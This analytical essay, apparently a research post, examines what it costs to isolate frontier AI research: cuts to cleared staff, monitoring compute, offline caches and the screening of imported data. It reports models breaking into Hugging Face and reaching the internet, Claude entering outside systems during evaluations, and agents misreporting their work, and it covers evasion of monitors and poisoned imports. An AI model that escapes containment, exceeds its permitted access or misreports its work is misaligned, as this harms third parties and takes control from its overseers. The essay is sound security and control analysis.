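Most of this is still in the future, and AI progress has been slower than the scenario assumed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project found that its scenario's quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. If the whole forecast slipped proportionally, the cut to 100 people would come in about May 2029 instead of December 2027. This adjustment is crude, because the grading covered only 2025 and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up since. Labs don't publish how many employees know their main secrets, so outsiders can't check the figure of 2,000 or see whether any lab has started to reduce that number.

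Dean forecast that the US government would step in after China stole a model's weights in 2027, but the government offered help with security and vetting earlier, in June 2026. That same month, Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to two models. This shows how quickly a lab can shut people out, although they lost access because of export rules and the lab had not automated their work.

These cuts would also create a temporary risk, because the 1,900 people who lost access would remember what they had learned, and a competitor could hire those who left. Their knowledge would go out of date, probably quickly if research was moving fast. The SL5 draft restricts what SenL-5 staff may do after they leave, but a lab that adopted the draft only after the cuts would have no such agreement with most of the 1,900.

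### Handing the task to an AI

A lab can also limit what each insider can do. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls one way of doing this "trust displacement". Some jobs require permissions that a dishonest employee could misuse. If an AI can do such a job, the lab can transfer the permissions from its staff to the AI and have people ask the AI when they need something done.

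The essay's example is system administration. Administrators type commands that control the lab's servers, which may also let them copy things they shouldn't. Under Redwood's proposal, they would describe what they wanted in English and an AI would write the commands. A spy would then have to get the AI to produce a harmful command from a plain description, rather than hiding the harm in a command they had carefully written themselves.

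Trust displacement would make it less dangerous to let each person inside, but it would not save much vetting under the current SL5 draft. An administrator who only made requests would still sit in a secure area and so need SenL-5 clearance or an escort. The draft also requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to help approve any operation on the weights. For Redwood's idea to lower staff costs, the Task Force would have to relax these rules for people whose permissions an AI had taken over.

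Redwood Research also expects AI to make strict permissions easier to set up. Software that limits each program to exactly what it needs has existed for years, but few people outside the military use the strictest kind because setting it up is so tedious. Somebody has to write perhaps a hundred lines of rules for one script, run the script, find out which permission is missing and try again. An AI could probably do this quickly, which would save the most time at a lab where agents were running many experiments.

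The essay describes the overall risk reduction from these methods as very uncertain. It also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI doing the sensitive work is not trying to undermine the lab's security.

### Agents as insiders

Dropping that assumption raises the main objection to the idea that automation makes isolation cheap. An agent needs no background check or parking space, but the lab has to be able to trust it with its access to code, results and computing power. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, apply ideas from personnel security to AI and observe that AI systems, like people, vary in trustworthiness and can do harm, especially if an outside attacker subverts them. Thiergart and colleagues likewise treat both misaligned and compromised models as insider threats.

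An AI agent can be an insider risk without being malicious. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* points out that the US government's definition of insider risk covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". An agent that destroyed a dataset by mistake would therefore qualify. The paper is about AI models inside government agencies. It argues that the risk from these models can be indistinguishable in practice from the risk from staff, and that existing insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted to them.

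Checking agents costs less per worker than checking people. A lab has to vet each employee, but it can evaluate a model once and run 10,000 agents on copies of it. However, the copies share the model's faults, so if the model is untrustworthy, all 10,000 agents may be. By contrast, if 1% of a staff of 2,000 people are disloyal, the other 1,980 might notice them. The lab also has to repeat the evaluation for each new model, probably more often than every 13 months, and more often still if the agents speed up research.

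The SL5 draft deals with this by confining the agents' experiments and limiting their permissions. That is sensible if the model might be an insider threat, but it conflicts with trust displacement, which gives an AI the permissions that people used to have. A lab can hand over only the tasks for which it trusts the AI at least as much as the employee the AI would replace. For the rest, it has to keep a cleared person or pay for closer supervision of the agent.

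### What monitoring costs in computing power

The best public figure for the computing needed to supervise agents comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a company statement from August. OpenAI had just expanded its monitoring to cover all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors (the computing used to run models, as opposed to adjusting their weights), though the share varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a spokesperson as saying that the figure reflects internal research, which makes it relevant to research speed.

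If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power that agents use, a lab with a fixed budget of computing power loses a sixth of the work its agents could have done, rather than a fifth. Suppose the lab has *B* for running and monitoring agents, and the agents use *W*. Monitoring takes another 0.2*W*, so *W* + 0.2*W* = *B*, and *W* = *B*/1.2, or about 83% of the budget. A job that would have taken the whole budget ten days now takes twelve.

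The effect on research as a whole is probably smaller, because labs also spend computing power on training runs and other experiments, much of which doesn't need this kind of monitoring. If running agents took up half of the lab's research computing, the overhead would add 10% to the total, and the lab could do about 91% (1/1.1) as much research on the same chips.

Most of this overhead would exist without isolation. OpenAI is not an isolated lab and still has the 20% overhead, and any connected lab that uses powerful agents has similar reasons to watch them. The comparison depends on how much the two labs' overheads differ. If the isolated lab's overhead is *m* and the connected lab's is *n*, the isolated lab's agents take (1 + *m*)/(1 + *n*) times as long to do the same work. If both overheads were 20%, the ratio would be 1, and if the isolated lab's were 30% and the connected lab's 20%,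 it would be about 1.08.

The isolated lab could also do less monitoring than its rival. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on workloads where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems, and internal or external networks. An air gap removes access to external networks, so the lab might decide to monitor some work less closely. If its monitoring overhead were 10% and its rival's were 20%, its agents would finish the same work in about 92% of the time. But a lab that isolates itself because it fears the most capable states may want to monitor everything more closely than its rivals do. Nobody has published the monitoring overhead of an isolated lab, and I expect the difference to be small compared with the 20% itself.

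### Staff to answer the alarms

Isolation complicates the human side of monitoring more than the automated side. When OpenAI's system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In a connected lab, the people on call can work from home on a laptop. In an isolated lab, they have to get to a secure area first, because the records they need are on the inside network.

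An isolated lab with the same rule would need people on site day and night. Otherwise, a false alarm at night could stop the agents' work until somebody arrived. Keeping one person from each of the three teams on site for 168 hours a week would take 12.6 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. That is less than 1% of a staff of 2,000 but about 13% of a staff of 100. These people would also satisfy the two-person rule at their own site, which would offset some of the expense.

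### How much a small staff can review

People also have to review research that raises no alarm, and agents produce far more of it than anyone can read. Lermen (2026) estimates the gap in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*. An agent on current hardware can produce about 1,000 tokens (short chunks of text) a second, so 10,000 agents working continuously would produce about a trillion a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the agents' output.

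Lermen expects the gap to widen. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio will reach about a million by 2030. These figures assume 1,000 readers. With the 100 people in Dean's forecast, the ratio is already 100,000, and each person is responsible for 100 agents. Cutting the staff from 2,000 to 100 makes the secrets safer but removes 95% of the people who could check the work.

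Supervisors don't need to read everything agents write. The head of a large laboratory reads the scientists' results, asks questions and looks more closely at anything odd. OpenAI already works somewhat like this. According to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, its system for monitoring internal agents aims to keep the number of interactions that people review as low as possible. But summaries are useful only if agents write them honestly, and the agents in Epoch AI's test did not write up their work honestly.

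A better measure of the burden is the number of results that people have to check properly. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 agents each finish one result a day, a proper check takes two hours, and each reviewer spends four hours a day on checks. A staff of 100 reviewers can then check 200 results a day, and a staff of 1,000 can check 2,000. If one result in 100 matters enough to need a check, even the small staff can easily handle the 100 checks a day. If one in ten does, 1,000 results need checking each day. The large staff can still keep up, but the small one can check only a fifth of them, and research that has to wait for those checks moves at a fifth of the speed.

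So the same staff cut could leave the lab's speed unchanged or take away most of it, depending on how many results need a person's judgement. Nobody has published that number for a frontier lab. It should fall as agents become more reliable, but it could rise again if they begin to run many more experiments. Reviewers will also be tempted to check fewer results too soon. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation showing that people who watch a competent system gradually stop double-checking it, and a reviewer with a hundred agents to supervise and a queue of unread results has more reason than most to stop.

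A connected lab faces the same large volume of output, but it can add reviewers faster. It can hire a specialist this week, or ask one in another city to look at a result tonight. An isolated lab has to bring that person to the site, after either clearing them or finding an escort. It could prepare by clearing more people than it normally needs, but that would mean more vetting and more people who might leak.

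A lab can decide how far to cut its staff separately from whether to install an air gap. RAND notes that algorithmic insights can leak through conversations and visible screens, so a lab that wants to protect them has a strong reason to keep the number of insiders low. A lab that mainly wants to protect its weights can keep more reviewers, because reading about a result doesn't let someone copy two terabytes of weights. A lab that isolates its agents only to contain them doesn't need to cut its staff.

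## What research agents need from outside

However few people a lab employs, its agents still use outside inputs, which are the data, software packages, documentation, papers and services that research draws from beyond the lab's own network. The agents install software that volunteers maintain, read papers from universities, train models on public datasets and sometimes call a competitor's model. Behind an air gap, the lab has to store these inputs in advance, make its own versions or do without them.

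Some inputs are much easier to store than others. A dataset is as useful on a local drive as it is when downloaded, but a competitor's model normally runs only on computers the competitor controls. The table lists inputs from easiest to hardest to store. An offline cache is a stored copy of web pages or software that agents use in place of the live internet. The estimates of how quickly each substitute goes out of date are rough.

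| Outside input | Substitute behind an air gap | How quickly it goes out of date | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Copies of public datasets, and data that the lab's own models generate | Slowly | Agents can't use a dataset that nobody thought to copy |
| Software packages and documentation | An offline cache of packages and manuals | Over months, as new versions appear | Rare packages are missing, and some programs expect a connection |
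| Papers and web pages | An offline cache with its own search tool | Within weeks in a fast-moving field | Recent results and obscure pages are missing |
| Human feedback | Old ratings, cleared raters on site, or ratings by AI | With each new model | Old ratings don't cover a new model's mistakes |
| Other companies' models and online services | The lab's own models, or models with public weights | Whenever another company releases something better | Agents lose tools that exist only online |

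### Software and datasets

A lab can copy popular software in bulk, but research also depends on a lot of software that few people use. *AutoSOTA* (2026), which describes a system of agents for reproducing and improving published AI models, notes that research code is rarely self-contained. Before the agents can run a paper's experiment, they have to install the packages it depends on, obtain the datasets and base models, and fill in whatever the original researchers left out. Each new paper may need something nobody inside the lab has used.

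Agents that train models also rely heavily on downloads. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small language model, one GPU, ten hours and internet access, and asked them to train the model to do well on a particular test. The agents had to find their own training data. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for a dataset of programming problems and trained the model on it. The evaluation then failed because a small configuration file was missing. The agent downloaded the file from Hugging Face with a single command, and the model's score eventually rose from 0 to 37%.

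In an isolated lab, the same agent would have needed both the dataset and the file to be in the offline cache. The file would be there if the lab had copied everything published alongside the base model, but if it had copied only the weights, the agent would have to write the file itself or wait for someone to bring it in. Rank and colleagues did not run the agents offline for comparison, so their experiment shows what agents fetch when they can, but not how much worse they would do without it.

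Documentation may be a bigger problem than code. In informal discussions of programming offline with a local AI model, people describe manuals that exist only as websites, which are awkward to download and hard to search afterwards. A few programs also won't run without an internet connection, even for tasks that don't need one.

A lab can look for such gaps before it isolates itself. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for chief information security officers, proposes recording which websites employees visit, with their consent, and finding a substitute for each. For example, the lab might download Wikipedia and buy some employees a separate computer for social media. Recording what agents fetch should be easier, because their software can log every request. But the log covers only past projects, and the next one may need different packages.

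Even if a lab compromises by cutting every connection except the one for installing software, models may still get out through it. OpenAI's models got out through a link of this kind in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

### Human feedback

Human feedback is harder to store than a dataset because much of it concerns outputs that don't exist until the lab trains the model. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, or pay specialists to correct a model's work, and then train the next version on this feedback. An isolated lab can't simply send new outputs to outside raters. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect, since a thief could use them to train an imitation or work out how the model was built.

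The lab could bring cleared raters onto the inside network, but that would reverse some of the staff cuts that make isolation cheaper. It could also have its own models do the rating, which is fast and needs no clearance but may pass on the models' blind spots. Public products stay outside the air gap, and the lab can import records of customers' conversations to get some fresh human feedback, but those records concern the released model rather than the one researchers are working on.

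Human feedback matters least for work whose results can be checked, which is also the work agents already do best. The shortage of raters should therefore do the least harm to the research that a lab can automate first.

### The same agents with and without web access

The most direct evidence on what agents lose without the web comes from engineering. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Six were machine learning tasks, such as teaching a small language model chess tactics, extending the amount of text a model can handle at once, and speeding up code that runs on AI chips. Five models attempted every task eight times with web search and eight times without, for a total of 2,080 runs.

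Search raised the average score by 0.3 points on a scale where 100 is the estimated best achievable result, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.8. By contrast, when Cole and colleagues raised the time limit from half its normal length to the full length, the four strongest of the models they tested this way gained between 4 and 11 points. An agent that spends half its time waiting for a file would therefore probably lose much more than one that has no search tool.

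The effect may have been tiny because the agents rarely searched. Only 13% of runs used the web when the instructions merely mentioned it. The researchers repeated five of the tasks with two of the models, this time telling them to study earlier work before writing any code. Of these 80 runs, 79 searched, but they scored the same as runs with a matching instruction and no web access.

The researchers also examined 363 runs that had used the web. The agents' finds changed the final result in 110 of them and clearly helped in 72. But of the 180 ideas that agents took from the web and used, 132 also turned up in the same model's offline runs. The most useful finds were often small technical facts. One agent that had already planned a faster program for an AI chip looked up the exact form of an instruction and had a working version nine minutes later. A lab could easily store a chip manual so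 that agents could look up such details offline.

These results are encouraging for isolation, but the experiment left out some of the hardest parts of isolation. The agents with web access searched a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026, and neither group could download packages, data or models. The experiment therefore measures the effect of losing stored web pages, but not of losing the downloads that agents relied on in PostTrainBench. The researchers also chose tasks on which existing public methods left most of the work undone, which probably made search less useful than it is in ordinary research.

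Evidence from other fields supports this. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), a study of coding agents, web access accounted for less than 1% of the agents' tool calls, although a single call can save hours. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), agents try to settle open mathematical conjectures without a network connection, but with access to a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. The collection had made no difference to accuracy in an earlier test on other conjectures, but the developers kept it in case future models make better use of it.

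None of these studies compares the same agents on whole AI research projects with and without the internet. The closest experiments each tested only one condition. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), the agents worked offline so that they could not find the papers whose decisions they had to reconstruct. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open scientific problems, allowed internet access because looking things up is "essential to conduct research".

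Cheating makes it hard to compare agents fairly with and without internet access. In an early version of *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write software documentation, agents found the original solution online in 31% of runs. A connected agent can therefore beat an offline one by copying, which wouldn't help a lab working on an unanswered question. *Into the Unknown* avoids this problem because the original authors confirmed that they knew of no published answers to its questions. Rerunning its agents without the internet would be a good test of how much isolation hurts their performance.

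Such a test might show a larger effect than OWE-Bench did, because open research involves choosing a problem as well as solving it. In the experiments that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes, agents drew both their problems and their techniques from the papers they had collected. Without access to a paper, they could not use its ideas or check whether it had already reported their results.

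### Stored collections in place of live search

Storing large amounts of text is cheap. *OpenResearcher* (2026), a project that generates training examples for search agents, built an offline search engine from 15 million web documents. These came to about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Making sure the collection contains the right pages is harder. The OpenResearcher team had about 6,000 questions with known answers, so it searched the live web for each question together with its answer and added the pages it found. A research lab can't use this method because it doesn't know in advance what its agents will ask, let alone the answers.

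*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports that agents trained with an incomplete copy of Wikipedia scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained with a more complete one. This gap was larger than the difference between training algorithms. It almost disappeared when the training included only questions that the incomplete copy could answer, so the missing pages were the cause.

An isolated lab would also have to train its agents without the live web, even if customers later used them on it. Studies disagree about how much this matters. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained the same agent once with live Google search and once with a local Wikipedia collection. Live search improved accuracy by 1.88%, but local training was 13 times as fast. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained on stored or simulated web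 data consistently did worse than those trained on the live web, but it compares agents that came from several teams and probably differed in other ways too. The ProMMSearchAgent experiment is better evidence about the effect of live search because it changed only the search tool, although the training was short.

The search tool matters as well as the collection. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests agents on a fixed set of documents. Connecting GPT-5 to a stronger search tool raised its accuracy on this test to 70.1% and reduced the number of searches. Storing whole pages also helps. In *SearchGym* (2026), a small model that could open pages averaged 52.1% across four tests, compared with 47.0% for a version that saw only the search results.

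A stored collection well matched to the task can even beat the live web. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) measured how much of a topic agents covered in long research reports. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% with a stored copy of English Wikipedia and 36.5% with its own web search. The comparison favors the stored copy because the paper's marking scheme was built from Wikipedia. The two versions also followed different procedures. But a lab that knows its subject can do something similar by storing the papers, manuals and code that its field uses most.

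### Running the lab's own model inside

An isolated lab would need the AI model itself more than any other tool, but a frontier lab can run its own inside. The model also replaces part of the web, because it has learned from so much of it. This may explain why search added so little in OWE-Bench, where agents often named the right method before they looked it up. One programmer working offline found that a small model from 2023 could supply a name that a stored encyclopedia could not, because searching the encyclopedia required knowing what to look for. A model's knowledge also goes out of date, but the lab can train new models on recently imported text.

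Running a model in a closed environment is already a familiar idea. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argues for air-gapped language models in defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. One reason it gives is that a cloud provider can see everything its customers send, and the report cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT.

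RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators could already build SL5 facilities for running trained models, using proven technology. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses one-way data links. It also relies on fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. An analyst putting questions to a finished model can work with fixed software, but researchers constantly modify their software and models, so the design would not suit them without major changes.

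The SL5 draft is meant for research and allows more flexibility, but it still limits how much output the lab's most sensitive models can send. These models run inside Weight Enclaves, and their answers count towards the hardware limit on outgoing data.

Suppose Lermen's 10,000 agents, at 1,000 tokens a second each, run on a model inside an enclave and send all their text to the outer network. At about four bytes per token, they need 40 megabytes a second. A bandwidth limit that high would let a two-terabyte set of weights out in about 14 hours. The limit of one megabit per second, which would keep the weights from getting out for six months, could carry the output of only 31 agents.

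Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the traffic, such as sending out the model's answers without its intermediate reasoning. If one token in 100 had to leave the enclave, the same 10,000 agents would need 0.4 megabytes a second, and the weights would take about 58 days to get out, which might give the lab enough time to notice. So a lab can keep its best model behind the air gap, but letting the model send out unlimited text would weaken the protection of the weights.

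### Products from other companies

Staff also use other firms' models and tools, and the lab's own model may not be an equal replacement. On OWE-Bench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 44.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 32.8%. If these were the best models each company had, Anthropic's engineers would lose nothing on such tasks by giving up their rivals' models. Engineers at the other two would lose access to a model that scores 10 points higher than OpenAI's and 22 points higher than Google's, a far greater loss than losing web search.

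The real loss is probably smaller, because labs have unreleased models that may narrow the gap, and a connected lab that takes secrecy seriously might forbid its researchers from sending sensitive code to a competitor anyway. But a lab that falls well behind in model quality can't count on its own assistant to make up for isolation.

Outside agent software matters less to companies that write their own. Rank and colleagues ran some models both in their developers' agent software and in OpenCode, an independent alternative. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's software and 7.7% in OpenCode. Gemini 3 Pro also did better in Google's software, and Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in both. On this evidence, a lab that brings its own model and agent software into isolation would lose little by giving up independent tools like OpenCode.

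Some research uses other companies' models to grade results. Rank and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5-mini to grade their tests of creative writing and medical conversation. An isolated lab other than OpenAI would need a different grader, so its scores would no longer be strictly comparable with published ones. Comparing a new model with its rivals is easier. The lab can test the rivals' models on a connected computer outside, which reveals no secrets if the test questions are public, and carry the results in.

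### How data gets in under the SL5 draft

Everything in an offline cache has to cross the air gap at some point, and so does anything the lab forgot to store. The SL5 draft sets out a route for this material that begins in a staging area physically separate from the lab's internal systems. This route applies to anything a model might take in, including training data, test questions, prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video.

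Automated detectors then scan the material for content designed to attack AI systems. An attacker might add examples to a dataset that give a model a hidden behaviour, write text that tricks a model into ignoring its rules, or disguise harmful code so that an AI reviewer approves it. The lab sets the detectors' sensitivity, and the draft advises stricter settings for riskier material, such as training data and the code that runs the lab's infrastructure.

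Material that passes the scan can move to the inside network. If the detectors flag something, fail to process it or give an unclear result, it goes into quarantine, where a person decides whether to let it in. The lab can have people review everything in quarantine or only a sample large enough to check that the detectors work.

That choice makes a big difference for large imports. If a lab brought in 15 million web documents and the detectors flagged one in a thousand, 15,000 documents would go into quarantine. At five minutes each, a full review would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 weeks of one person's working time. The lab could leave out most of these documents with little loss. But if the detectors flagged a package that an agent needed that afternoon, the agent would have to wait for a reviewer, and the draft sets no deadline for the review.

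The draft is also inconsistent about how much people have to review. Its detailed rules require a person only for quarantined material, but its summary says that external data stays in staging until it "completes automated detection and human review". Read literally, the summary would require human review of every import, so agents could wait hours or days for even the most ordinary package, and the lab would need far more reviewers. The detailed rules seem more likely to reflect the intended policy, but a later version should clarify this.

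An offline cache needs continual maintenance even if nobody adds anything to it, because the lab has to scan the items again when its detectors improve significantly. This requires recording which version of the detectors checked each item. The lab also keeps samples of any attacks it finds and uses them to update the detectors.

The greatest weakness of this route is that the detectors may not work. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of such content an open research problem and say the best available defences are not good enough against the sophisticated attackers SL5 is supposed to stop. They require labs to invest in detection research and acknowledge that fully addressing the threat will take breakthroughs.

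An attacker who can't connect to the lab's network could therefore plant harmful material in a public dataset or software package and wait for the lab to import it. The air gap would make it hard for the material to send anything back, but the material could still spoil experiments or mislead the agents. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might target software and training data at the same time to do more damage.

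This gives the lab a reason to import as little as it can. The OWE-Bench results suggest that agents can do without many web pages, so the lab could be selective about which pages it imports. It has less choice about packages and datasets, although agents can write some small packages themselves. Writing a package avoids the risk of importing a stranger's code, but this is safer only if the lab trusts the model that writes it.

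## What OpenAI and Anthropic paid to cut live internet access in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut off live internet access for models they were training or evaluating, in order to contain them. Neither company built an air gap, but OpenAI described some of the costs of the change, which makes this the closest real example of what isolating AI research costs.

### From the July incident to offline training

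OpenAI acted first. Right after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI said in its August statement that it restored code execution fairly quickly by a more limited and secure route. It then reviewed its workloads (jobs such as training runs and evaluations) one at a time. Some could restart under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

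On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Under its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already committed to pausing development if a model reached the critical level.

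On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.) During the pause, it hardened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, although smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

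The next pause came a month later, after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its top training work for 11 days, until 1 October. On 23 October, the company announced that all its frontier training now ran without the live web.

Anthropic had taken a similar step on 9 October, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But when it reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's July disclosure, it found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' real systems during hacking evaluations. This probably explains why it began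 with evaluations.

Losing live internet access should disrupt evaluations less than training. An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks, so the lab can identify and store the pages and files they need. Running an evaluation also leaves the model unchanged, so a poor stored copy can make the scores misleading but cannot make the model worse. The main drawback is that scores from a stored copy of the web may not be comparable with earlier scores from the live web.

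### How OpenAI's offline cache works

Frontier models have to practise finding information, operating websites and using software. OpenAI could have removed web tasks from training altogether, but *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) points out that training would then no longer match the work that models do later.

OpenAI therefore built an offline cache of many real web pages, indexed so that a model can search and browse much as it would online. The model can also run code and operate a computer, but each task has its own list of permitted tools, files and services. *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026) reports that all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning now works this way, and that models may not use the live web in training or in most evaluations.

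虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) notes that researchers already had similar environments for testing agents, such as WebArena. OpenAI had to make this method work for all its frontier training, which takes far more pages and much stronger barriers around them.

OpenAI says it made the rule because alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure are not yet good enough for frontier models to train online. It intends to keep the rule until it has better safeguards. *Securing our frontier model training environment* also points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, unlike the released models that customers use.

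OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet fully isolate its systems, because they need outside connections to run and monitor experiments. These include connections for performance metrics, logs and authentication (checking who or what may use a system). The company therefore has to restrict traffic on these connections and prevent unauthorised movement between its internal systems.

A lab that wanted an air gap would have to run its own metrics, logging and authentication services on the inside network, or do without them. These services can run without the internet, as they do on air-gapped military networks. The obstacle is probably that OpenAI built its research systems around outside services and would need time to replace them.

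### The costs OpenAI disclosed

In August, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not quantify either, but it described the engineers' work, which gives some idea of the scale.

They built stronger sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code) for any job that runs model-written code. They redesigned network controls so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet or another internal network. They removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing access permissions and began to improve the collection of security logs. Each of these changes affects many research jobs, and any job that relied on a removed service has to be changed before it can run again.

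That caused much of the delay. Jobs involving Astra or models specialised in hacking had to meet the strictest requirements. Some Astra training and evaluations already met them, but on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still paused until OpenAI could move them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the longest wait was for research on making models more capable, where delay most affects a lab's competitive position.

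OpenAI also spent heavily on testing the new boundaries. It gave teams of its strongest models the source code and configuration of its research systems and had them look for weaknesses in a separate copy of those systems. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. 程 estimates the cost at tens of millions of yuan, or several million dollars.

This is a small sum for a frontier lab, on the order of 1% of the cost of a state-of-the-art model. The whole exercise also used fewer tokens than the 10,000 agents in Lermen's estimate would write in a day of automated research. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's figure may include the models' input as well as their output.

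Security and infrastructure staff, with help from OpenAI's cloud suppliers, still had to reproduce each problem the models found and confirm that the repair worked. OpenAI also sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. Other labs can use these fixes for free, so the next lab to isolate its training should have less to repair.

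The table sorts the costs by their main cause and by whether they recur.

| Cost | Main cause | One-off or lasting | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping jobs that ran code or used the internet, July | Containment | One-off | Code execution returned fairly quickly, other jobs later |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Containment and monitoring | One-off | 14 days |
| Moving workloads to new environments | Containment | Mostly one-off | A significant number still waiting on 18 August |
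| Holding back the largest planned run | Evidence of alignment | One-off | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Pause in September | Containment and monitoring | One-off | 11 days |
| Testing the boundaries | Containment | Lasting | Hundreds of billions of tokens in the first large exercise |
| Keeping the offline cache up to date | Containment | Lasting | Grows with the range of tasks |
| Monitoring models | Containment and alignment | Lasting | Roughly 20% of the inference computing monitored |
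| Safety documentation for frontier runs | Alignment | Lasting | Needed for each run |

### One-off and lasting costs

Most of the lost time was one-off. The two pauses with known lengths total 25 days. If all of OpenAI's frontier research had stopped on those days, the company would have had 340 working days instead of 365, and its research would have taken about 1.07 times as long (365/340). In a later year with no pauses, the factor would return to 1, apart from the lasting effects.

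The real figure for 2026 could be lower, because smaller runs continued during the first pause and chips freed by a paused run can do other work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during this period, so some of the time went into other research. The figure could also be higher, because the 25 days exclude the July stoppage and the workloads that stayed paused after the rest had restarted.

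Testing is the lasting cost most likely to grow. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that it doesn't know about, so it can't test the boundaries only once. Each stronger model may need a new round of tests, and the lab has to fix any flaws those tests reveal. The computing is affordable, but engineers' time may be harder to spare. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, which would lower one of the main costs of isolation.

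Interruptions to research are a smaller but lasting burden. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. In September, the job kept running for about two and a half hours after the alarm sounded and people began investigating. Faster stops make an incident less dangerous, but a false alarm now interrupts a run before anyone has checked it. The amount of research lost depends on how often the alarms are wrong.

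### Isolation, alignment and other causes of delay

Some of the delay had little to do with isolation. OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. With the same doubts about its model, it would have had to wait even if its network security had been perfect.

On 28 September, midway through the second pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would also add work to every such run, with or without live internet access.

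OpenAI's other pauses, in July and September, came after its models reached the internet when they were not supposed to. A working air gap would have prevented both incidents and made the pauses unnecessary, so it would be misleading to attribute these delays entirely to isolation. They are better seen as a result of adding isolation late, with research already under way and models already able to exploit the gaps. A lab that started early would still have to do the engineering, but it could move its workloads across in stages.

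It is harder to tell how much of the two-week summer pause to attribute to isolation. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. In its statement, it also cited its own rapid research progress and Astra's possible hacking abilities. It used the pause to harden its environments, which is part of isolation, and to expand its monitoring, which any lab with such capable models would need to do. OpenAI did not say how much of the two weeks went to each.

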